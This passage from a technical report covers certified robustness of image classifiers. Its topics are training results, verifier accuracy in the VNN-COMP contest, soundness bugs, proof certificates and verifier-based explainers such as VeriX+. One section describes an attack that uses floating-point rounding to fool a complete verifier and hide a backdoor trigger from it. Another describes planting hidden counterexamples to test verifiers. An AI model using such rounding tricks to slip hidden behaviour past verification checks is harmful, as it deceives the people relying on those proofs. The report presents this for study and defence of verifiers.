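| Adversarial | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
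| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| MTL-IBP, contest networks | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the results was up to half a percentage point, so the small differences between SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that either method is better. At 8/255, all the certified methods have verified accuracies within about one percentage point of each other. Neither comparison includes CIFAR-100.

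At 8/255, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 12.6 points lower than the ordinarily trained network's, and the contest network's is another 21.5 points lower. The contest network is provably robust on 35.49% of the test images, while the adversarially trained network classified 35.93% correctly under attack. The further loss of 21.5 points therefore brought proofs but little or no additional robustness. At 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points and certified training lowers it by another 5.1. On TinyImageNet, the drops are 1.2 and 5.6 points.

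These verified accuracies are probably higher than the networks would achieve on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test images, as is common in this field. When they instead tuned on 20% of the training images, test results were worse at both CIFAR-10 radii. Part of the drop could be because setting those images aside may have left fewer to train on, but they conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance.

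### Better training or a stronger verifier?

How much a stronger verifier helps depends on how the network was trained. For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255 in *Expressive Losses*, CROWN proves 34.64% of the test images, and branch and bound proves 35.44% with up to 1,800 seconds per image. IBP alone proves 34.61% for the paper's MTL-IBP network with α = 0.5, which is very likely the same one. IBP, the simplest method, therefore already proves almost as many images as branch and bound.

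On the same network at 2/255, CROWN proves 51.35% and branch and bound proves 63.24%, nearly 12 points more. IBP would probably prove much less than CROWN, because Mao and colleagues found that interval bounds are far from exact on the best networks for this radius.

The choice of verifier can change which training method looks best. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN at 2/255. The IBP network had a verified accuracy of 53.21%, ahead of MTL-IBP at 50.09% and SABR at 46.29%. The published MTL-IBP and SABR networks reach about 63% with branch and bound. The IBP network could not reach 63% with any verifier, because its accuracy under attack is only 57.50%.

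Much of the recent progress at 2/255 therefore depends on training and verification together. Because branch and bound can handle some unstable neurons, MTL-IBP can give the interval bound a very small weight and keep more clean accuracy. With only CROWN available, the weight would have to be larger, which would lower clean accuracy.

This also complicates tuning. Branch and bound takes too long to run on hundreds of candidate networks, so Kaulen and colleagues used fast methods, up to CROWN, to choose among them. At 8/255, CROWN and branch and bound ranked the final MTL-IBP networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical order). At 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have discarded networks that branch and bound would have ranked highly.

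Long time limits matter much less. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the same set of best networks and, at 2/255, reduced the time needed to verify the MTL-IBP candidates from 1,311 to 208 hours. On TinyImageNet, keeping the same set required a limit of 250 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than raise time limits to gain a few more proofs.

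At 8/255, a better verifier could hardly help. On the contest's standard network, α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the network's verified accuracy above 36.83%. Further progress at this radius has to come from different networks.

Training is fairly fast. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports about 5 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network and less than 8 hours to verify one at 8/255. For ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, training took about 4 days and verification about 12 days.

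### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the data. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and each input has one strong feature, which is also +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each input also has 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3 times the class plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier can be almost perfect. But if every value may change by 0.6, an attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95% however well one trains it.

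Photographs may well contain weak features like these, but the features probably do not force a loss of 34 points. People still recognise a picture after changes of 8/255. Photographs of different things nearly always differ by more than 16/255 somewhere, so changing each by up to 8/255 cannot make them identical. A function that is both accurate and robust on all such photographs must therefore exist. However, a network may not be able to learn it from 50,000 images, and a verifier may not be able to prove it robust.

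Adversarial training gives more direct evidence. At 8/255, the EDAC network had a clean accuracy of 78.95% and classified 42.48% of images correctly under attack. Unless the attack missed many counterexamples, CNN-7 can be much more accurate than the certified networks and at least as robust. Most of the accuracy the certified networks lose at this radius would then come from making their robustness provable, rather than from robustness itself.

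Part of this drop in accuracy seems to be inherent in IBP. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that interval bounds become nearly exact only when training constrains the weights strongly, as when w shrinks in the example. The results at 8/255 fit this explanation. IBP reached 34.97% in 2021, and five years of new loss functions and tuning have raised the best result for this kind of network by only about half a percentage point.

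Other kinds of network can pass the barrier near 35%, so it is not a limit of the dataset. SortNet, a 2022 architecture designed to be robust by construction, reached 40.39% verified accuracy at 8/255 with a clean accuracy of 54.84%, according to the comparison in *Expressive Losses*. But it was well behind SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, where it reached 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet, where it reached 18.18%.

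On an easy enough task, training for verification barely reduces clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for MNIST at a radius of 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and a verified accuracy of 98.37%.

Some images also seem to be hard for every method. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 452 of the 10,000 test digits on which none of six certified networks was provably robust. If the networks failed independently, we would expect no such digits. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. But all six training methods use interval bounds, so the networks may instead share a weakness of IBP.

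### Tuning, width and data

Poor tuning explains part of the accuracy loss in earlier papers. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP had a clean accuracy of 37.56% and a verified accuracy of 26.09% when it was introduced. With the same loss and architecture, Mao and colleagues then reported 35.97% and 27.73%, and Kaulen and colleagues 39.75% and 30.67%. The verifiers differed, but at least 2 points of the last increase in verified accuracy must come from training, because Mao and colleagues' network had an accuracy of only 28.49% under attack, and verified accuracy cannot be higher than that.

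Older methods also improved. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP rose from 67.60% to 76.33% clean accuracy and from 57.11% to 60.94% verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute such gains partly to a gradual transition from the ordinary loss to the certified one, a feature that later work had dropped. Newer methods therefore have a smaller advantage over older ones than their original papers suggested, especially at 8/255.

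Making the network wider raised clean accuracy but did not reliably raise verified accuracy. The 2026 contest networks include a wide version of CNN-7 for each dataset and radius, and its clean accuracy was always higher, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Verified accuracy rose only on TinyImageNet, from 27.81% to 28.35%. At 2/255, timeouts make the comparison unreliable. At 8/255, verified accuracy fell from 35.49% to 34.60% with almost the same number of timeouts, so the wide network really was provably robust on fewer images.

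Kaulen and colleagues also tuned networks of several widths and depths at 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The wide CNN-7 did very well overall, but for SABR more than half of the best networks had the standard width. The shorter limit may have favoured smaller networks.

They trained only on the standard training sets, so their results do not show how much extra images would help. Other researchers are trying to get more from the same images through distillation, which means training a network to imitate another, called its teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses teachers that withstand attacks, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses CNN-7 for both teacher and student. If most of the lost accuracy is due to making the network's robustness provable, a certified network could recover some of it by imitating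 such teachers.

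## How far can a reported proof be trusted?

A proof from one of the leading verifiers is usually right, but a result listed as "verified" can be wrong because of a bug or a rounding error. The verifier may also use a method that establishes the result only with high probability. In 2026, no tool lost points for a wrong answer on the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet benchmarks, but in 2025, the tool that reported the most proofs on CIFAR-100 was wrong on 19 of them.

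### Rounding

The mathematics of verification assumes exact numbers, but networks and most verifiers calculate in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 is still 16,777,216, because the correct answer needs one more binary digit than the format has. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

$$(1+16{,}777{,}216)-16{,}777{,}216=0,\qquad 1+(16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)=1 .$$

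Suppose a network's margin is 0.5 minus this sum. In the first order the margin is 0.5, and in the second it is −0.5. A verifier that adds in the first order could report a proof, even though a computer that adds in the second order would misclassify the image.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) turned this weakness into an attack. They built networks whose real robustness was very different from what the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues reported. They could also give an existing network a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its answers, which the verifier missed completely. The simplest version of the attack is easy to spot, but they found ways to disguise it. Very small changes to the weights stop this attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible and argued that exact verification must account for every detail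 of how a network does its arithmetic.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Rounding can still invalidate a proof, though, if a lower bound that the proof relies on is positive by less than the rounding error. A verifier can rigorously account for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them slightly looser.

PyRAT is the only tool in the 2026 contest whose developers claim floating-point soundness, and according to Ladner and colleagues, they claim it only for CPU calculations. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year, so the claim may not cover its proofs on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller but does not guarantee that the errors are too small to matter.

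Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same image could produce different outputs on different hardware. A counterexample that was valid during a tool's run could therefore show no violation when the organisers replayed it. The 2026 contest specifies which software replays the images, so everyone gets the same verdict. However, Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so its verdict may differ from the exact mathematical answer in borderline cases.

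### From first place to a score of zero

Because of this problem, Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of scores for 2025. One counted a counterexample only if, when replayed, it violated the property exactly, while the other allowed a tolerance of one in a million. On CIFAR-100, adding the tolerance moved NNV, the star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University, from first place to last.

| Tool | Reported proofs | Refuted | Score, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance | Score, small tolerance |
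|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 190 | 0 | 100.0 | 19 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 67.9 | 0 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 45.3 | 0 | 66.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 27.4 | 4 | 40.3 |
| CORA | 0 | 10 | 5.3 | 0 | 7.8 |

NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Both still received full points for these answers under zero tolerance. With the small tolerance, the counterexamples counted against NNV. It earned 1,710 points for its other 171 proofs and lost 2,850 for the 19 errors, which left it with a score of zero. In the overall ranking it fell only from fifth place to sixth.

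Rounding, rather than different outputs on different hardware, may be the main reason the 19 counterexamples failed the exact test. Attacks often push colour values to the edge of the allowed range, and rounding can then put them just outside it. If that happened here, moving the values back by a millionth would probably leave valid counterexamples, and NNV's answers would be wrong.

NNV's answers also form a pattern that an ordinary bound calculation would be unlikely to produce. The table implies that NNV reported a proof for all 171 instances that no tool refuted, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 of them. NNV also reported proofs for 19 of the 29 refuted instances. On TinyImageNet, where the network has a very similar design, it proved nothing.

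A statistical method is a plausible explanation. In 2025 NNV had a mode based on conformal prediction, which tests a random sample of images and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The mode was probably new to the contest that year, because it is the only part of NNV that uses a GPU, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists NNV's 2024 entry as running only on the CPU.

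But Kaulen and colleagues do not record which benchmarks NNV used conformal prediction on. VeriVITAL, the group that develops NNV, describes the tool's contest strategy in *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* as a search over 100 random samples followed by a star-set calculation, and does not mention conformal prediction. The 190 answers could therefore have come from conformal prediction or from a bug in the star-set code. NNV's 2026 results on CIFAR-100 look more ordinary, with about half as many proofs and no penalties.

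### What a probabilistic guarantee asserts

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for most images within the perturbation radius, while a formal proof covers all of them. NNV's version, which VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* explains, draws m of these images at random and runs the network on each. It scores each image by how far the network's output lies from a typical output, sorts the scores, and takes the one at a chosen rank as a limit. If every output within the limit gives the same class, the program can report the network as robust.

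VeriVITAL uses 100,000 images and sets the limit at the second-highest score. It calculates, with a confidence above 99.95%, that more than 99.99% of images drawn in the same way stay within this limit. If at least one image in 10,000 exceeded the limit, a sample of 100,000 would contain ten or more such images on average, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about 0.05%.

This still allows up to one image in 10,000 to be a counterexample, and an attacker needs only one. Random images also tend to lower the margin much less than the worst image does. Suppose the margin of the original image is 200, and each of the 3,072 colour values can raise or lower it by up to 1. An attack that follows the gradient can lower the margin by 3,072 in a single step, which is more than enough to produce a counterexample. In a random image, most of the changes cancel out and the margin typically moves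 by about 32, so random sampling would find a counterexample only about once in five billion images.

SobolBox, the contest entry that relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound, reported 795 of 1,080 properties as proved on a 2025 benchmark for a sentence classifier with only 30 inputs. With the small tolerance, the organisers marked 382 of those 795 verdicts as wrong.

Conformal prediction only needs to run the network, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of unstable ReLUs. VeriVITAL recommends it for pixel-labelling networks, which can have millions of parameters. To get a tighter bound, NNV can train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one. It then bounds the small network's outputs with star sets and uses conformal prediction only for the difference between the two networks. The sampling has to be repeated for every test image.

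Randomised smoothing, another probabilistic method, does cover the worst case, but for a different classifier. It adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability of at least p, the answer cannot change within a distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

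where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program has to estimate p from samples, and there is a small chance, often set to 0.1%, that the estimate is too high. The proof also applies only to the noisy classifier, so it says nothing about the original network run without noise.

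On CIFAR-10, randomised smoothing can match certified training at small radii. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified about 65% of test images at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. This covers every change within a perturbation radius of 2/255, because changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a distance of only 0.43. α,β-CROWN verified a similar share, 66.04%, for the contest's certified network at that radius, although the smoothed classifier was a much larger pretrained network. At 8/255 the distance reaches up to 1.74, and the smoothed classifier's certified share was already down to about 35% at a distance of 1.

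### Bugs that agreement between tools cannot reveal

The known counterexamples in the CIFAR-100 benchmark exposed incorrect results from NNV, but they would miss many other bugs. Most verifiers begin with an attack, which finds these counterexamples easily, so a tool with a faulty bound calculation would still get these instances right. Its errors would occur on instances where attacks fail, and no other tool has a counterexample to reveal them.

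At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported a proof for every instance in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the α,β-CROWN team later helped discover that these results were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this problem by training networks with planted counterexamples. They start with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 values and random labels. For half of the inputs, they pick a random change close to the edge of the allowed range and train the network to give the wrong answer there. The other half have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every property is false.

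The hard part is hiding the counterexamples from attacks. The loss has two terms:

- The first rewards the network for misclassifying the planted image, but only until the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
- The second is ordinary adversarial training. Training on only the newest attack tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the method keeps the 300 most recent attacks for each input.

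After training, Zhou, Shen and colleagues attacked each network from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and with several other strong attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that survived these attacks, 206 across 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from images that the network classified correctly, at radii of 0.2 and 0.5.

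They then gave the networks to four verifiers and found false proofs from three of them. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. On one of these networks, both tools "proved" all nine false properties when splitting on neurons.

The two tools made the same mistake because they use the same library to compute bounds. The library treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, "proved" 19 of the 20 false properties of the vision transformers and all ten false properties of a network with smooth activation functions. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used the Gurobi solver but did not find the exact cause.

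α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use the same library, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement with PyRAT is stronger evidence because PyRAT computes its bounds differently, but it proves fewer instances.

None of the verifiers reported a false proof on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This is mildly reassuring for the networks in this report, but the evidence is limited because the verifiers left many of the properties undecided, and an "unknown" result cannot reveal a bug. On the networks with three convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved only 17.5% of the properties without a planted counterexample.

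The contest added its own version of SoundnessBench in 2025, with 50 properties that were all false. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50. NeuralSAT refuted 30 but "proved" 12, and CORA refuted none and "proved" 18. With zero tolerance, the organisers counted these false proofs as correct, and NeuralSAT scored 84 out of 100. With the small tolerance, both tools scored below zero. The network used only standard layers, so such errors also occur outside unusual designs. However, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so the tool's perfect result is not an independent test.

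The 2026 version very probably includes some true properties, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances without a contradiction. Vibecheck refuted another 39 and made no errors. α,β-CROWN refuted 45 and gave one wrong answer, while NeuralSAT refuted 13 and gave eight wrong answers.

For another contest benchmark with known answers, its proposer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 3-SAT formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, and encoded them as ReLU networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 questions correctly. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

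Contest penalties are a poor measure of false proofs because they also cover invalid or missing counterexamples. In 2026 Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier, received none in more than 3,100 answers on the main benchmarks. That is a good sign, but about 1,950 of those answers were proofs, and most of those proofs could not be checked against a known result.

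Developers can also look for bugs inside the verifier. ACT runs sample images through the network and checks that the network's values lie within the bounds ACT has calculated. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the final answer is right. The check cannot catch every bug, as ACT's penalties in the contest suggest.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could remove most of these doubts by writing out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou does this. Marabou records its search as a tree that branches wherever the search split into cases. Each branch must end with a reason why that case contains no counterexample.

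The first two-neuron network had a margin of 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ and needed three cases. A counterexample would require h₁ + h₂ to be at least 2.5. In the case where both neurons are active, the constraints are

$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad x_1\le 1 .$$

The certificate for this case can be the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 for the first, second and third constraints. Adding the constraints in these proportions gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the 2.5. Whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some list of multipliers produces a contradiction like this.

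The checker adds up the constraints, weighted by the verifier's multipliers, and confirms that the result is a contradiction. It also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. How the verifier found the multipliers doesn't matter. The checker can do this in exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the proof. But the proof then applies to the network in exact arithmetic, and the program that runs the network still rounds.

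Elboher and colleagues point out that the size of these certificates depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. β-CROWN needed an average of 1,536 cases per CIFAR-100 instance it proved. A certificate that stored one four-byte number per ReLU for each of those cases would take roughly 1.8 gigabytes for the large CIFAR-100 network. It would also have to justify the range of every hidden neuron, which could take much more space.

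Producing certificates also slows Marabou down, because it has to switch off some optimisations that its proof format does not support. Isac and colleagues introduced Marabou's certificates in 2022 and tested them on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have about a thousandth as many ReLUs as the large CIFAR-100 network. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the contest as a longer-term goal.

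α,β-CROWN already computes much of what a certificate would need. A checker could take its tuned slopes and multipliers as given, since any allowed values produce a valid bound, and redo only the final calculation for each case.

Elboher and colleagues propose to make certificates smaller by first shrinking the network. Their method merges neurons with similar ranges and replaces them with an interval wide enough to cover the error. The certificate combines a proof that the smaller network has no counterexample with a proof that its outputs always include those of the original. To save time, the verifier first searches for a proof without recording anything, and produces a certificate only once it succeeds. If the smaller network is too crude, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect considerably smaller certificates, but leave a full implementation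 and evaluation to later work.

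## How is a verifier turned into an explainer, and what does that cost?

An explainer runs a verifier on the same image many times, each time with a different set of pixels free to change. It keeps a pixel fixed only if, with that pixel freed, the verifier can no longer prove that the prediction stays the same. The usual procedure needs one run per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image takes up to 17 hours at a minute per run. Published experiments mostly avoid such times by using very small networks.

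### From abduction to a perturbation radius

Abduction means reasoning backwards from an observation to facts that would be enough to account for it. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies this idea to neural networks. The observation is the prediction, and the facts are the values of some of the pixels. The method encodes the network as constraints for a mixed-integer solver, fixes those pixels, and requires a different prediction. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the fixed pixels guarantee the original prediction.

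In this version the free pixels could take any value, which makes explanations large. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. On average, an explanation contained 64% of the 784 pixels and took 53 seconds to compute.

Limiting how far the free inputs can move can make an explanation much smaller. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with a three-input classifier. The classifier returns class 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. Suppose all three inputs are 1. If free inputs can take any value, an explanation has to fix all three, because raising any one of them to 100 changes the class. If each input can move by at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ cannot then exceed 4.

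Huang and Marques-Silva showed that any complete robustness checker can compute such explanations, provided it can hold chosen inputs constant. Explainers can therefore benefit from every improvement in verifiers. They tested this with Marabou on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which are far larger than the networks of a few tens of ReLUs that earlier formal explainers could handle. Each network has only five inputs, so an explanation took five runs of Marabou.

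La Malfa and colleagues (2021) had already limited the changes for networks that classify text, and Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) had done so for images in *VeriX*.

### Minimal explanations and smallest explanations

Let S be the set of pixels held fixed. S is a formal explanation of the prediction c for the image x if

$$\min_{\substack{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\\ x'_S=x_S}}\;\min_{i\neq c}\bigl(f_c(x')-f_i(x')\bigr)>0 .$$

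This is the formula for local robustness with the added condition x′_S = x_S, which means that the pixels in S keep their original values. A minimal explanation stops being an explanation if any pixel is removed from it, but a different explanation may contain fewer pixels. If none does, the minimal explanation is also a smallest explanation.

Suppose the margin is 1, and changes to pixels A, B and C can lower it by up to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, with the effects adding up if several pixels change. Fixing A is enough to guarantee the prediction, because B and C together can lower the margin by only 0.9. Fixing B and C is also enough, because A alone can lower it by only 0.9. Both explanations are minimal, since A together with either of the other pixels can lower the margin by at least 1.3, but the one containing only A is the smallest.

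The example also shows why an explainer cannot just test each pixel separately. None of the three pixels can change the prediction alone, but together they can lower the margin by 1.8.

To find a smallest explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues collect counterexamples. Each one shows a group of pixels that can change the prediction together, so an explanation has to fix at least one of them. Their program finds the smallest set of pixels that includes at least one from every group found so far, then checks whether fixing that set guarantees the prediction. If not, the solver returns a new counterexample and the program tries again. In the worst case, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

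On a dataset with 16 congressional votes per politician, the smallest explanations averaged 3.46 votes and the minimal ones 4.56. On the handwritten digits, the program found no smallest explanation within an hour. Explainers for images therefore usually compute minimal ones instead.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

VeriX starts with every pixel fixed, then frees them one at a time in a chosen order, running the verifier after each. If the verifier proves robustness, the pixel stays free in later steps. Otherwise VeriX fixes it again and adds it to the explanation.

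The final set is a valid explanation because the verifier has proved robustness with all the other pixels free. It is also minimal if the verifier is complete and never runs out of time. Each pixel in the set was kept because freeing it, along with the pixels already freed, allowed a counterexample. Freeing more pixels later cannot remove that counterexample, so the pixel still cannot be freed at the end.

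In the three-pixel example, if VeriX tests A first, A stays free because the margin can fall only to 0.1. B and C then both fail, so the explanation contains two pixels. If VeriX tests A last, B and C stay free and only A fails, so the explanation contains one pixel.

An incomplete verifier can make an explanation larger than necessary. Suppose its lower bound is always 0.2 below the true margin, and VeriX tests pixels A, B and C in that order. With A free, the bound is −0.1, so the verifier cannot prove that A is safe to free, and VeriX fixes it. With B free, the bound is 0.3, so B stays free. With B and C both free, the bound is −0.1 again, so VeriX also fixes C, although the true margin is 0.1 and fixing A was enough. The explanation is still valid but not minimal. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the same holds if the explainer fixes every pixel on which the verifier times out.

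Wu and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits at a radius of 5% of the brightness range. VeriX explanations averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds with a complete verifier, compared with 331 pixels and 106 seconds with an incomplete one.

Each failed test with a complete verifier also produces a counterexample, which shows why the pixel must stay fixed. In one explanation of a handwritten 1, different pixels rule out an 8, a 5 and a 2. Many of them lie in the black background, because white strokes there would make a different digit. A heat map of the brightest or most influential strokes could easily miss these background pixels.

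### Choosing the order

VeriX sets each pixel to zero, or inverts its brightness, and measures how much the score of the predicted class changes. It then tests the pixels from least to most sensitive. On the handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, while random orders gave 294. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the difference was smaller (357 pixels versus 384).

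But setting a pixel to zero can be a much larger change than the radius allows. An improved version, VeriX+, lets one pixel at a time vary within the radius and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. Wu, Li and colleagues compute these bounds for all pixels in parallel, using interval arithmetic or CROWN (*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2024). VeriX+ tests the pixels with the highest bounds first, because varying them can lower that score the least.

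In the three-pixel example, the order is C, B, A, which leads to the smallest explanation. Starting with the least harmful pixels would work for any number of pixels if their effects added up, because it fits as many as possible into the margin. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the order is only a good guess.

### Testing many pixels in one run

VeriX+ can also free pixels in batches. Its binary search splits the ordered list in half and tries to free the first half at once. If the verifier proves robustness, all those pixels stay free after a single run. If not, the program splits that half again and continues until it reaches single pixels. It then does the same with the second half. With a complete verifier, this produces the same explanation as freeing them one at a time, because the order has not changed.

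QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004 that Wu and colleagues adapted, also splits the list in half. But if it cannot free the first half, it tries the second half before looking for smaller batches. This can change the order in which it frees pixels and lead to a different explanation.

The table shows the three-pixel example with the unfavourable order A, B, C. Both batch methods start with A and B as one half and C as the other.

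| Method | Verifier runs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 3 | B and C |
| Binary search | 4 | B and C |
| QuickXplain | 5 | A |

QuickXplain fails to free A and B together, so it tries C and frees it. It then fails to free A but frees B, leaving only A.

Testing pixels in batches reduces the number of verifier runs most when nearly all the pixels can be free. For a fully robust image of 1,024 pixels, binary search needs two runs and QuickXplain needs 11. If no pixel can be free, binary search needs 1,535 runs and QuickXplain needs 2,046, both more than testing every pixel separately.

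### The first results on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX+ on two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 1% of the colour range, or about 2.5/255. They used the first 100 test images but left out those on which the network was robust, because the explanation for such an image is the empty set. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation, out of 1,024, and the average time. Rows two to four each add one change to the row above.

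| Method | Fully connected: pixels | Time | Convolutional: pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 588.9 | 438 s | 664.8 | 1,617 s |
| Likeliest rival classes first | 588.9 | 358 s | 664.8 | 1,034 s |
| Binary search | 588.9 | 292 s | 664.8 | 448 s |
| Order based on bounds | 465.8 | 239 s | 553.5 | 371 s |
| QuickXplain instead of binary search | 465.7 | 317 s | 552.8 | 482 s |

The change in the second row is that VeriX+ tests the highest-scoring rival classes first. The verifier has to rule out all nine rivals to free a pixel, but a single counterexample is enough to fix it, so with this order a failed test usually ends early. The order could matter even more on CIFAR-100, which has 99 rivals.

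The new order made the explanations about a fifth smaller. QuickXplain then removed less than one more pixel on average and took about a third longer than binary search. With VeriX's original order, it had removed about 12 pixels from the convolutional network's explanations. QuickXplain seems to help mainly by partly correcting a bad order.

These times are weak evidence about modern image classifiers. The specifications list only 20 ReLUs for each CIFAR-10 network, while the large CIFAR-100 network in the annual contest has 286,820. Even on these tiny networks, the explanations covered about half of the image.

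### Hours for a single image

Testing one pixel at a time takes d × t seconds, where d is the number of pixels and t is the time per run. With a limit of 60 seconds per run, the worst case is

$$1{,}024\times 60\ \text{s}\approx 17\ \text{hours},\qquad 4{,}096\times 60\ \text{s}\approx 68\ \text{hours}$$

for images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. Explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could take more than 19 years on one machine. With the 1,000-second limit that Kaulen and colleagues used for verification, a single CIFAR-10 image could take almost 12 days.

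Most runs should finish before the limit. β-CROWN took about eight seconds on average for the CIFAR-100 instances it could prove, and at that speed 1,024 runs would take 2.3 hours. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with an incomplete verifier on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs, which took 8.5 seconds per pixel and 2.4 hours per explanation.

However, an explainer tends to produce hard verification queries. It keeps freeing pixels until the smallest margin is barely positive, and the verifier then needs very tight bounds to prove that it is positive. The contest's benchmark instances are not built this way, so their average times may underestimate how long queries take when computing explanations.

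Processing pixels in batches does not remove this problem. In both VeriX+ methods, a pixel enters the explanation only after a failed run in which it was the only pixel added, so an explanation of 553 pixels needs at least 553 failed runs. A failed run is fast if an attack finds a counterexample within seconds, but one that ends in a timeout takes the full time limit.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban found that on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, finding even one counterexample can be infeasible, and they designed their explainer FaVeX for such cases. FAME and network abstraction instead try to reduce the computation needed to prove that pixels can be left out of an explanation.

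### Do the explanations depend on arbitrary choices?

A formal explanation depends on the radius, and nothing in the definition determines which radius to use. Suppose the effects in the three-pixel example grow in proportion to the radius:

| Radius | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Half the original | none of the pixels |
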